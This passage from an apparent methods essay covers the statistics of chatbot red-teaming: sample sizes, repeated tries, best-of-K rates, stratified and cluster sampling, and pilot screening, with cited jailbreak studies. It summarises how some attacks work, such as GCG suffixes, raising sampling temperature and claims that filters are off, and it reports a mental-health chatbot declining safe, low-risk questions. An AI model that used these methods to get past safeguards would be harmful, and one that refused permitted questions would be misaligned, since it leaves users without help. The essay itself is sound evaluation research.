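Prompts that closely resemble each other behave partly like repeats. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows this with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many versions of a maths problem from one template. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 points across repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.24 points, because versions of the same template tended to be equally easy or hard. Estimates of this increase from pilot data were close to the measured one (3.49 times, against 3.52). But on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, taking 40 tasks from only eight sources made almost no difference, because tasks from the same source were hardly more alike than tasks from different sources.

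The invented pool has this problem, since its 600 prompts are 200 base prompts in three framings each. Suppose 0.10 of the 0.14 between-prompt variance comes from the base prompts and 0.04 from the framings. Then 300 runs on 150 base prompts, each in two framings, give the same standard error (3.2 points) as 200 runs on 200 different base prompts in one framing each. The extra 100 runs don't make the overall ASR estimate more precise, although they would help a team that wants to compare framings.

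Changing how the budget is divided doesn't remove a judge's bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes variation in items, prompt wording and repeats, which averages out within a study, from the effects of fixed choices such as the scoring method. The team would have to score some answers by another method to see how much that choice matters.

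### When repeats are worth their price

The comparison so far assumes that a new prompt costs no more than another try of an old one. That is often false when experts have to write the prompts. Let *c*ₚ be the cost of preparing a prompt and *c*ᵣ the cost of sending it once and scoring the answer. A study with *m* prompts and *k* tries each then costs *m*(*c*ₚ + *kc*ᵣ), so a budget *C* pays for *m* = *C*/(*c*ₚ + *kc*ᵣ) prompts. Putting this into the variance formula gives

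(*B* + *W*/*k*)(*c*ₚ + *kc*ᵣ)/*C*.

When the brackets are multiplied out, only two terms depend on *k*. One is *Bc*ᵣ*k*, which grows with every repeat because the team can afford fewer prompts. The other is *Wc*ₚ/*k*, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

*k* = √( (*c*ₚ/*c*ᵣ) × (*W*/*B*) ).

In practice *k* must be a whole number. For the same budget, a second try improves precision if *c*ₚ/*c*ᵣ is greater than 2*B*/*W*, and a third improves it further if the ratio is greater than 6*B*/*W*. In the invented case *B* is twice *W*, so a second try is worthwhile only if preparing a prompt costs more than four times as much as running and scoring it, and a third only if it costs more than twelve times as much.

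Suppose an expert needs 30 minutes to write and vet a prompt, while a run takes two minutes including automatic scoring and a quick check. The formula gives *k* = √(15 × 0.5), or about 2.7. With 50 hours to spend on one chatbot, the options are:

| Tries per prompt | Prompts the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 4.8 points |
| 3 | 83 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 60 | 4.9 points |

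Three tries are best by only a small margin, so a slightly wrong *k* does little harm when each new prompt takes this much of the budget. Repeating prompts is a serious mistake when new ones take little of the budget, as the 300-run example showed.

Testing more chatbots also weakens the case for repeats. If every chatbot gets every prompt, each extra round of tries has to be run on all of them. With five chatbots, a round takes ten minutes instead of two, the ratio falls from 15 to 3, and one try per prompt becomes the best choice for estimating the individual ASRs. The calculation for the gaps between chatbots is slightly different, because differences in difficulty between shared prompts partly cancel out. The invented team has already written its 600 prompts, so it has little work left on each prompt and should generally try each one once.

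*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, similarly finds that, for a fixed number of queries, adding questions reduces the variance most, and it advises against sampling the same wording repeatedly. But it recommends at least three wordings of each question, because fewer give too little information to estimate how much the wording matters. By the same logic, the invented team could try a small random subset of its prompts twice to estimate *W*, and the rest once.

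### Thirty questions, asked 100 times each

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, took the opposite approach and put 30 suicide-related questions from an earlier study to each of four models 100 times, for 12,000 answers in total. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. An automated judge recorded whether each answer responded directly to the question. GPT-5 responded directly 54% of the time and Ash 11%.

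Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, and the paper calls it "our Ash model". HIT Consultant (2025), a health technology news site, also describes Slingshot's clinical team fine-tuning it. This tie doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at what the study counted as good behaviour. Direct answers can be harmless. Clinicians had rated some of the questions as very low risk, and GPT-5 always answered those directly, while Ash did so only 5% of the time. Part of Ash's low overall rate of direct answers therefore comes from not answering questions that are safe to answer.

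The published rates for each question show how much the repeats improved precision. For GPT-5, *B* is about 0.19 and *W* about 0.06. If the 30 questions were a random sample of similar ones, the standard error would be 8.0 points with 3,000 runs and 9.2 points with each question asked only once. Asking 3,000 different questions once each would reduce it to 0.9 points.

Stamatis and colleagues compared the models using chi-square tests that treat each run as a separate observation. This is defensible for claims about these 30 questions, but it makes the evidence about suicide-related questions in general look far stronger than it is. The 43-point gap between GPT-5 and Ash is large enough to remain statistically significant after correcting for repeated runs of the same question, but a gap of five or ten points might not be.

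Their jailbreak test used even fewer prompts, with one scripted conversation about suicide and one about self-harm, each repeated 100 times on five models. The judge scored every turn, for a total of 10,000 answers, and every model behaved safely at least 98.9% of the time on both scripts. With so many repeats, the results are strong evidence of how the models handle these two scripts, but very little evidence of how they would handle others.

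Repeating each prompt helps reveal failures that a single run would probably miss. Stamatis and colleagues argue that most published evaluations use too few runs to detect failures that are rare but clinically serious. In their tests, GPT-5.1 answered one of the highest-risk questions directly in only one of 100 runs. A failure with a 1% chance of occurring in each run has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. A product with millions of users will often produce failures this rare. But when only one run in 100 appears to fail, the team needs to read that answer, since an automated judge could easily make one mistake in 100.

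### Counting any success in *K* tries

Repeats create a further problem if the team counts a prompt as successful whenever any of its tries works. This is a *best-of-K* rate, and it has a different estimand from the average over single tries. A prompt that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try will succeed at least once in *K* tries with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% with three tries and 40% with ten. A tester who tries up to twice more after each refusal from one chatbot, but not from the others, can therefore nearly triple that chatbot's apparent attack success rate without finding a better attack.

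The two measures can rank chatbots in opposite orders. Suppose every prompt has a 5% chance of working on chatbot A, while on chatbot B a tenth of the prompts always work and the rest never do. With one try per prompt, the expected ASRs are 5% for A and 10% for B, so A is safer for a user who asks once. With the best of ten tries, they are 40% for A and still 10% for B, so A is more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

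Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The study's researchers reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG takes 500 steps to adjust a string of text that is added to the harmful request, and the researchers then collected a single answer. Generation Exploitation changes the model's sampling settings, not the request. The researchers collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the one most likely to count as a success.

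A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so we can't tell from the reported gap which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have taken 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced along the way and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

They then tested how much of Generation Exploitation's success came from the settings and how much from the number of tries. They gave the same 100 harmful requests to the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 and collected 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the one-try ASR stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. The best-of-49 rate rose as they increased the temperature, which makes the model's answers more random.

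The reason is that success rates became more even across requests. At higher temperatures, some requests that had worked fairly often worked less often, while others that had almost never worked gained a small chance of success. The average barely changed, but a small chance on each try makes at least one success in 49 tries much more likely. In the notation above, *B* fell and *W* rose while their sum stayed about the same.

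In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests from a large jailbreak study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The original study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also counting any success in about 50 tries. The best method reached 88%, and many of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that some of the 160 requests were harmless, so 83% overstates the danger. Still, repeating a plain request did about as well as some elaborate attacks.

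Best-of-*K* is a sensible measure if the study is about an attacker who keeps trying. The team then needs to use the same *K* for every chatbot and report it with the rate. Best-of-*K* also requires a larger budget, because all *K* tries on a prompt produce only one result. With 300 runs and *K* = 10, the team has 30 results, and a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the team saves the verdict on every try, it can calculate the one-try rate from the same data.

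### How many prompts a 10-point gap needs

Before choosing the number of chatbots, the team should decide how small a difference it needs to detect. Suppose chatbot A's true rate is 30% and chatbot B's is 20%. The team gives each chatbot its own random prompts, tries each once, and tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The number of prompts per chatbot is then approximately

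*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 291.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle bracket adds the two chatbots' variances. Because the gap is squared, halving it requires about four times as many prompts. A given gap is easier to detect when both rates are low, and 15% against 5% needs only 138 prompts per chatbot.

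Repeats can replace some of these prompts, but they require many more runs. If two thirds of each chatbot's variance lies between prompts, as in the invented case, trying each prompt three times reduces the requirement from 291 prompts to 226 but increases the number of runs from 291 to 678.

Each additional chatbot in this design needs another 291 prompts and 291 runs. If the budget stays at 500 runs, every chatbot gets fewer prompts instead:

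| Chatbots | Prompts per chatbot | Gap the study can detect, if one chatbot's rate is 30% and the other's is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 11 points |
| 3 | 166 | 13 points |
| 4 | 125 | 15 points |
| 5 | 100 | 16 points |
| 6 | 83 | 17 points |

If every chatbot gets the same prompts, adding a sixth chatbot requires more runs but no new prompts. To stay within 500 runs, the shared set has to shrink from 100 prompts to 83. Sharing prompts usually makes the estimated differences between chatbots more precise than the table suggests, so its figures are a cautious starting point.

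More chatbots also mean more comparisons. Five chatbots form ten pairs, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the pair doesn't differ. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the number of prompts needed per chatbot to detect a 10-point gap from 291 to 493. If each chatbot gets separate prompts and each prompt is tried once, comparing five chatbots would then take 2,465 runs, almost five times the invented team's budget. If the team needs to detect gaps of about ten points, it should compare two chatbots, or three at most.

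## Building the prompt pool and drawing a random sample

A random sample can only represent the candidate pool it is drawn from, so the team has to build a sound pool first. Most pools combine several sources, and each source over-represents some kinds of request.

### Where the prompts come from

Public test sets are the quickest source of prompts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists more than a dozen. Most cover several fields, and some are limited to one, such as medicine or privacy. HarmBench, one of the best known, contains 510 harmful requests. According to *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), 400 of them are text only and 110 also involve other media, and its makers left out requests that could be innocent in some contexts.

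Jailbreak wordings shared online are also free. People mostly post the ones that worked on some chatbot, so this source over-represents past successes against the products that were popular at the time.

Companies can also take prompts from their user logs, which outside teams can rarely access. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) used an anonymised sample of safety-related ChatGPT prompts, sorted into benign, malicious and *dual-use*, meaning requests that look innocent but could serve a harmful purpose. A GPT-5 reasoning model was 10 percentage points safer than its predecessor o3 on the malicious prompts and 9 points safer on the dual-use ones. A pool built without ambiguous requests, like HarmBench, could have missed the improvement on dual-use prompts.

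Experts can write prompts for situations that public prompt sets cover badly. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to distressed teenagers, using 106 scenarios written by clinicians. For each scenario, the clinician filled in a form with the teenager's age, history, available support and opening message, and stated whether the case was real, a combination of several, a common pattern or invented. A second clinician then checked that the age, wording and level of risk sounded realistic. This process is slow and expensive, and the scenarios still reflect only what these clinicians have seen in practice, as Mock and colleagues acknowledge.

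Language models speed up prompt writing. For the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), researchers showed models some examples from each HarmBench category and asked for new ones. People then checked, edited and filtered the results, keeping 20 in each of six categories. Prompts written this way are likely to stay close to the examples in topic, even though the wording is new.

The largest pools come from crossing base prompts with framings. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) used attack templates to turn 1,600 basic prompts into 33,600, an average of 21 versions of each. Full crossing soon produces too many prompts to manage. For the safety report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had 1,120 test questions and 2,232 jailbreak templates. Every combination would have made about 2.5 million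 prompts, so the company paired templates with questions at random instead.

Goh and colleagues advise teams to write prompts that resemble real users' messages, target one risk each, fit the local language and law, and range from plain requests to subtle attacks. They found that most public prompt sets did not match the risks their organisation cared about. For example, a government chatbot has to stay out of party politics, while a test of a chatbot that teaches biology should not penalise it for answering medical questions.

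### Duplicates and prompts that developers have seen

Pools assembled from several sources contain duplicates, because public sets borrow from each other and people repost the same jailbreaks. Suppose one phishing request appears 12 times, in slightly different words, in the hypothetical pool of 600. A random draw of 100 will include it twice on average, while a request that appears once has only a one-in-six chance of being drawn. The team should therefore merge duplicates before the draw. A simple script can find exact copies by ignoring capitalization and punctuation, but finding different wordings of the same request takes a language model or a human reader. The exception is a sample of real users' messages, where repetition shows how common a request is in the target population. The team should preserve that information, either by keeping the duplicates or by merging them and weighting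 the merged prompt.

Developers may also have trained on public prompts, which can improve a chatbot's score without making it safer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports results for filter models, which screen messages for harmful content. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on 1,300 prompts from public sets, handling 91.0% correctly, but it handled only 33.8% correctly on 145 prompts that the researchers wrote themselves.

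Training on the public prompts could explain the drop, but so could the difference between the two sets. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the harm in the new ones was hidden in their context. Even a filter that had never seen either set might do much worse on the new prompts.

Researchers who train their own models can check directly whether their training data overlaps with their test prompts. *HARC* (2026), a paper on a safety-training method, reports that one public safety-training set shared topics with its test prompts but no exact wording. A team testing commercial chatbots can't do this because it doesn't have the training data. It could instead take a random 50 of its public prompts, rewrite each one without changing the request or the type of framing, and run both versions. If the rewritten prompts succeed much more often than the originals on one chatbot, its developer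 may have trained it on the originals.

### Requests that break no rule

A test has *content validity* when its items match what it claims to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2, each 50 times. They found that many of these requests lacked content validity. The requests come from a large jailbreak study, whose researchers wrote ten for each of 16 categories based on companies' usage policies.

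The jailbreak study sent each request once to several models without any attack. Between 31% (Llama 2 7B Chat) and 52% (Vicuna 7B) of the requests succeeded, and in categories such as adult content the rate reached 80% to 94%. These rates overstate how poorly the models were protected, because the adult-content requests included questions about how to use dating apps and how subscription websites charge customers, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids answering.

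Chouldechova and colleagues then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked what the chatbot could do, so it might reply that it could help and ask for details without producing any campaign material. Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, yet a judge that counted its other nine replies as successes would have given it an ASR of 90% in this category. The jailbreak study had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban, a conclusion that Chouldechova and colleagues call misleading.

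Harmless prompts can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a fifth of the pool is harmless and the judge counts any helpful answer as a success. Chatbot A answers 10% of the harmful requests and 95% of the harmless ones, while chatbot B answers 15% and 60%. Their ASRs are

A: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95% = 27%

B: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 60% = 24%.

B appears safer because it refuses more harmless requests, although it is weaker against harmful ones.

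To prevent this, two people can independently read each prompt in the random sample, rather than the whole pool, and decide whether a full answer would break the study's written rule. If they do this before anyone has seen an answer, the prompts they keep are still a random sample of the harmful prompts in the pool. The team needs to draw extra prompts to allow for those the readers reject.

### Simple and stratified samples

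In a *simple random sample*, every prompt in the pool has the same chance of selection, and so does every possible set of prompts of the chosen sample size. The easiest way to draw one is to have a computer shuffle the numbered list and then take prompts from the top. If the team later drops a prompt or finds time for 20 more, it takes the next ones on the shuffled list, so nobody chooses which prompts are added.

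Suppose the pool has 360 fraud prompts, 150 weapons prompts and 90 self-harm prompts. A simple random sample of 100 would include 15 self-harm prompts on average, but the number would range from 9 to 21 in about 95% of draws. To control that number, the team can draw a *stratified sample*, which means dividing the pool into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of prompts at random from each.

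Stratifying also makes the estimate of the overall ASR more precise when success rates differ a lot between strata. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, success rates for one version of DeepSeek's R1 model ranged from 0% to 75% across the six categories of plain harmful requests. If those were the true rates, a simple random sample from six equal categories would need about 170 prompts to match the precision of 120 stratified ones.

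The team may want more prompts from a small stratum than its share of the pool would give it. Suppose it decides to draw 30 self-harm prompts because it wants a usable figure for self-harm alone, and gets these results from one chatbot:

| Stratum | Prompts in the pool | Prompts drawn | Weight | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 360 | 40 | 9 | 4 |
| Weapons | 150 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 90 | 30 | 3 | 15 |

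Counting every success equally gives an ASR of 25%, which is too high for the pool because the sample contains twice the pool's share of self-harm prompts. Each prompt therefore needs a *weight*, the number of pool prompts it represents, which is the size of its stratum divided by the number drawn from it. The weighted successes are 4 × 9 + 6 × 5 + 15 × 3 = 111, so the estimated ASR for the pool is 111 out of 600, or 18.5%.

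The extra self-harm prompts cost very little precision here. Sixty fraud, 25 weapons and 15 self-harm prompts, in proportion to the pool, would also have given the overall ASR a standard error of about 3.6 points. But the standard error for self-harm alone would have been 13 points, compared with 9 for the sample in the table. (These figures assume that no two prompts share a base prompt.)

Weights can also correct a pool whose mix differs from the target population's. If self-harm made up half of the requests that matter, fraud 30% and weapons 20%, the same results would give an ASR of 32%. In general,

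ASR = the sum over strata of (stratum's share of the target population × ASR within the stratum).

Weighting categories equally is also a choice. The *FlagEval Findings Report* gives R1 an overall rate of 30%, the plain average of its six category rates. If the category with the 75% rate made up half of the target population and the other five shared the rest equally, the overall rate would be 48%. If the category with the 0% rate made up half instead, it would be 18%.

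### Variants of the same seed

Drawing whole groups of related prompts is called *cluster sampling*. Survey researchers do this to save travel, for instance by picking villages at random and interviewing several households in each. A red team might pick base prompts at random and test every framing of each, so that it has to vet each base prompt only once. The disadvantage is that each additional related prompt, like a near copy, provides less new information.

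The loss depends on the number of variants per seed, *m*, and on the correlation between the results of two variants of the same seed, ρ. If every seed has the same number of variants, clustering multiplies the variance of the ASR by the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of variants by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of unrelated prompts that would be equally precise.

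Mock and colleagues expanded their 106 scenarios into 983 versions. Clinicians chose which of three behaviours to vary in each scenario: how much the teenager reveals, whether they accept an offer of help, and how they react when the chatbot refuses something. For each comparison, a program ran the conversation up to the relevant point, copied it and continued each copy with a different reply from a simulated teenager. Two versions of a scenario could therefore share the chatbot's first few answers word for word.

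The average scenario has 983/106, or about 9.3, versions. If ρ is 0.3 (an assumed value), the design effect is 1 + 8.3 × 0.3, or about 3.5, and the 983 versions have an effective sample size of about 280 unrelated prompts. The standard error is then nearly twice what a calculation based on 983 independent prompts would give. The effective sample size would be about 540 with ρ at 0.1, and about 165 with ρ at 0.6. Each additional version adds less information than the one before, and if ρ is 0.3, even an unlimited number of versions of these 106 scenarios would be equivalent to at most 106/0.3, or about 350, unrelated prompts. The scenarios here have unequal numbers of versions, which usually reduces the effective sample size a little further.

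Mock and colleagues combine the versions of each scenario when they count failures. They rate each conversation on up to 22 safety criteria, and a chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, had 924 scored conversations without added safety instructions, but its 14.0% failure rate is based on 421 ratings, each covering one criterion in one scenario. Those ratings come from 106 scenarios, so they are not independent either.

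Taking the worst version also changes what the failure rate means. A single failing version is enough to count as a failure, so writing more versions raises the rate even if the chatbots behave the same. Without the added safety instructions, the overall failure rate across 18 chatbots was 43.3%. In the conversations that Mock and colleagues used to compare teenagers who accepted help with those who declined it, the rate was 19.9% for those who accepted and 23.7% for those who declined. These conversations cover only part of the test, so the gap between their rates and the overall rate has more than one cause, but 43.3% probably far overstates the chance of failure in a single conversation.

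Variants are much more useful for measuring the effect of what varies between them. Because the scenario stays the same, its difficulty largely cancels out. When the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal, failures rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 11.8 on diagnosing mental illness. Two unrelated sets of scenarios would have needed to be much larger to measure those changes as precisely.

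The invented team wants an overall ASR, so its best plan is to draw base prompts at random and pick one framing at random for each. Under the variances assumed earlier for its pool, two framings of the same base prompt have a correlation of about 0.48. Testing 33 base prompts in all three framings would give a standard error of 6.4 points, compared with 4.6 points for 100 base prompts in one framing each. GovTech's 33,600 prompts include 21 versions of each base prompt, so their effective sample size would be 4,800 if the correlation between versions were 0.3.

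### How far a small sample can be off

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested whether six models would write scam messages aimed at older people. It used four categories of prompt: plain requests, requests that claimed to be for academic research, requests that didn't mention any crime, and requests stating that the safety filters were off. Grok, a language model from xAI, expanded examples written by people into ten prompts for each category. That made 240 runs, which another language model judged.

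Heiding and Lermen report that Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, and that each of the other four models complied at least 70% of the time in one or more categories. With ten prompts per category, 70% means seven successes. A common way to show the uncertainty in such a small count is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate *r* from *n* independent prompts, its 95% version runs between

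( *r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96.

If a model complies with seven of ten prompts, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The same rate from 100 prompts would give 60% to 78%. Differences between models are also uncertain. If one model complied with seven of ten prompts in a category and another with three, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.18, well short of significance.

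The 70% is even less reliable because it was picked as the worst of four categories. A model with a true rate of 50% in every category would have a 53% chance of reaching seven out of ten in at least one. The ten prompts are also variations on a smaller number of examples, not a random draw from a larger pool. If all ten in a category came from one example and their results had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide about as much information as three unrelated prompts. The study is strong evidence that these models can be prompted to write scam messages, but weak evidence of how often they do so or which of the four weaker models is the worst.

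The study's content validity is better than its sample size. Heiding and Lermen tested whether the messages could do real harm by sending emails produced with similar techniques to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom (11%) clicked on a link. The requests that mention no crime are less clearly valid as tests. One asks for a message in which a grandchild in trouble asks a grandparent for money, and an honest user could make the same request.

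#### A perfect score from 50 random prompts

At the end of January 2025, Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1, DeepSeek's newly released reasoning model. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench's 400 text requests and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. The program found a jailbreak for all 50, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Because the program supplied the jailbreaks, Fortune (2025) was wrong to describe the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts.

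The Wilson interval for 50 successes out of 50 is 93% to 100%, so R1 might not have failed on all 400 prompts. If the attack couldn't succeed on 26 of them, a random draw of 50 would still miss all 26 about 3% of the time. For most purposes this hardly matters, and 50 random prompts were enough to show that the attack nearly always worked.

They were also enough to separate R1 from OpenAI's o1, but not from every other model. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, gives the ASR for o1 as 26%, with an interval of 16% to 40%. The remaining models ranged from 36% to 96%. The headline that R1 alone had failed every test was accurate, but at 96% the program had failed on only two of the 50 requests, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

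Later tests of R1 produced much lower rates, mainly because they measured different things. In DeepSeek's tests, published in a later version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the model gave unsafe answers to 65% of HarmBench requests, or 11% with the company's risk control system switched on. That system flags conversations containing certain keywords and uses a second model to decide whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek made the requests directly and tested jailbreaks separately, whereas Cisco's program searched for a wording that worked. Cisco also set the model's temperature to zero, which suggests it tested the model outside DeepSeek's public app.

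In DeepSeek's safety comparison, which gave each model the same requests, o1 gave unsafe answers 16% of the time and GPT-4o 27%. DeepSeek's own model, R1, ranked last without its risk control system and well above the rivals with it. DeepSeek has an interest in this outcome, and it reports only one figure for each rival. It attributes much of R1's weakness to copyright requests, such as asking for the lyrics of a famous song. A team concerned about violence or fraud could reasonably leave those requests out of its target population, and R1's rate of unsafe answers would then probably be lower.

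The *FlagEval Findings Report* found that a later version, R1-0528, gave harmful answers to 30.0% of 120 newly written plain requests and 39.6% of 96 jailbreak prompts. The version, the requests and the attacks had all changed since Cisco's test, so the fall from 100% to 39.6% doesn't show that DeepSeek had made the model safer. The same report cites *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) as evidence that R1 was more vulnerable than earlier models that lacked its long reasoning. Cisco's broad finding that R1 was weakly protected has held up, but the 100% figure applies only to the attack and model version Cisco used.

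### Subsets chosen to predict the full score

A team can sometimes reduce the number of prompts further by choosing those that best predict the score on the whole pool. The usual tool is *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In one common version, the probability that prompt *i* succeeds against chatbot *j* is

1 / ( 1 + e^(−*aᵢ*(θ*ⱼ* − *bᵢ*)) ).

Here θ*ⱼ* is the chatbot's general vulnerability, *bᵢ* is the vulnerability at which the prompt works half the time, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the prompt separates weak chatbots from strong ones. The team first needs results for the full pool on many chatbots to estimate *a* and *b* for every prompt. It then runs perhaps 30 informative prompts on a new chatbot to estimate its θ. Finally, it uses the formula to predict the result of every other prompt and averages the predictions to get an ASR for the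 pool.

If the new chatbot resembles the earlier ones, 30 well-chosen prompts can predict its ASR more precisely than 30 random ones, because the method also uses what the team learned from the earlier chatbots. The method fails when that knowledge no longer applies.

The formula describes each chatbot with a single number, θ, so it assumes that chatbots differ only in their overall vulnerability, not in the kinds of harm they are vulnerable to. The two versions of Gemini in the McGill audit had nearly the same overall ASR, but the newer one was much safer on self-harm and much worse on bullying, a change that a single value of θ cannot describe.

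Suppose the fictional-story framing separated older chatbots best, so all 30 selected prompts use it. The developer of a new chatbot has trained it specifically against fictional stories, which now work 2% of the time, while the other two framings in the pool still work 30% of the time. The true ASR on the pool is about 21%, but the selected prompts would probably produce one success or none, and the formula would predict a very low ASR for the whole pool. A simple random sample of 100 prompts would include all three framings and give about 21% on average, with a standard error of about 4 points.

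A new chatbot can also be so much safer than the earlier ones that the selected prompts provide almost no information about it. If all 30 prompts have *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and the new chatbot's θ is −2.5, each prompt has a 0.7% chance of success. The team would then have an 82% chance of seeing no successes, in which case it couldn't tell whether θ was −2.5 or much lower. The pool might still contain easier, unselected prompts that work on this chatbot.

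A random sample doesn't depend on how earlier chatbots behaved, and a team can calculate its sampling error without any previous results. The hypothetical team hasn't tested its pool on dozens of chatbots, so it should sample at random. A team that has those results could use them to choose a subset of prompts for routine checks between versions. Whenever a company releases a new model, the team could add a random sample to check whether the subset still predicts results for the full pool. Choosing prompts by their results in a small pilot is a different method and has its own biases.

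### Requests missing from the pool

Weights can correct a pool that has too few prompts of some kind, but not one that has none. All of Heiding and Lermen's prompts were in English, for example, so no sample of them could show how the models handle Spanish-language requests for scam messages.

The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose the pool covers 70% of the harmful requests that matter, and a chatbot's true ASR on that part is 15%. The other 30% consists of ambiguous, dual-use requests, which the team left out because they are hard to score. If *x* is the unknown ASR on the missing part, the ASR for the whole target population is

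0.7 × 15% + 0.3*x*,

which could be anything from 10.5% to 40.5%. Testing 10,000 prompts from the pool instead of 100 would make the 15% more precise but leave this range unchanged.

The gap affects comparisons in the same way. Suppose chatbot B has a lower ASR than the first chatbot on the covered part, at 10%, but complies with 40% of the dual-use requests, while the first chatbot complies with only 20%. B looks safer on the covered part, but its overall rate is higher, at 19% compared with 16.5%. A team can look for gaps by listing the kinds of request in its target population before collecting any prompts, then counting the prompts it has of each kind. Where the count is zero, it can write new prompts and treat them as a separate stratum, or state that its conclusions don't cover requests of that kind.

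## Pilot screening of prompts

A pilot is a small test that a team runs before its main study. It can expose faults in the procedure, such as a script that stops halfway through a conversation. Teams also use pilots to decide which prompts to keep, which is called *pilot screening*. They often say that they kept the "responsive" prompts, which can mean prompts that get any usable answer or only those that get a harmful one. In the second case, the team is choosing prompts by the result it wants to measure.

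### Four kinds of screen

| Screen | Question | A prompt it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Run check | Does the prompt run at all? | One that is longer than the app accepts |
| Content check | Is it clear and on topic? | One that asks for something harmless |
| Harm screen | Does it draw a harmful answer from some chatbot? | One that every chatbot in the pilot refuses |
| Separation screen | Does it tell chatbots apart? | One that all the chatbots refuse, or that all of them answer |

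The run check and the content check are unrelated to how safe a chatbot is, but the harm screen and the separation screen both select prompts based on the outcome.

A run check can accidentally become a harm screen. If a chatbot replies that it can't help, the prompt has run and the refusal is a result. A team that records refusals as "no response" and drops those prompts removes the evidence of safe behaviour. Filters make this mistake easier to make, because a blocked message can look like a technical fault. If the McGill researchers had discarded every conversation that Meta AI's filter blocked, they would have excluded the product's main protection from their results. To tell a fault from a block, testers can send a harmless message of the same length and format. If that also fails, the cause is probably technical.

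The content check needs only human readers, and it should come before any harm screen because harmless requests pass a harm screen easily. In the earlier invented pool, a fifth of the prompts were harmless, and chatbot A answered 95% of those and 10% of the harmful ones. If the team keeps only the prompts A answered, it keeps harmless prompts equal to 19% of the pool and harmful prompts equal to 8%, so 70% of the selection is harmless.

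Mistakes by the judge build up in the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the safe answers. The harm screen then passes 45 prompts that drew harmful answers and about 48 that didn't, so more than half of the selected prompts are errors. Someone should read the answers to every selected prompt before the main study begins.

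### The case for screening on harmful answers

When chatbots refuse nearly every prompt, a random sample produces few failures. Suppose chatbot A fails on 4% of the pool and chatbot B on 2%. With separate random prompts for each chatbot, detecting this difference takes 1,137 prompts per chatbot, by the same sample-size formula used earlier for a 10-point gap. If a screen could pick out an eighth of the pool that contained every prompt on which either chatbot fails, the failure rates among the selected prompts would be 32% and 16%, and 108 prompts per chatbot would be enough.

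The pilot runs also count toward the budget. If one prompt in eight passes, finding 108 that pass takes about 864 pilot runs. Giving the selected prompts to both chatbots brings the total to about 1,080 runs, compared with 2,274 without a pilot. The saving grows with the number of chatbots, because one pilot can serve them all. No team has the perfect screen these figures assume, but the potential saving makes screening tempting.

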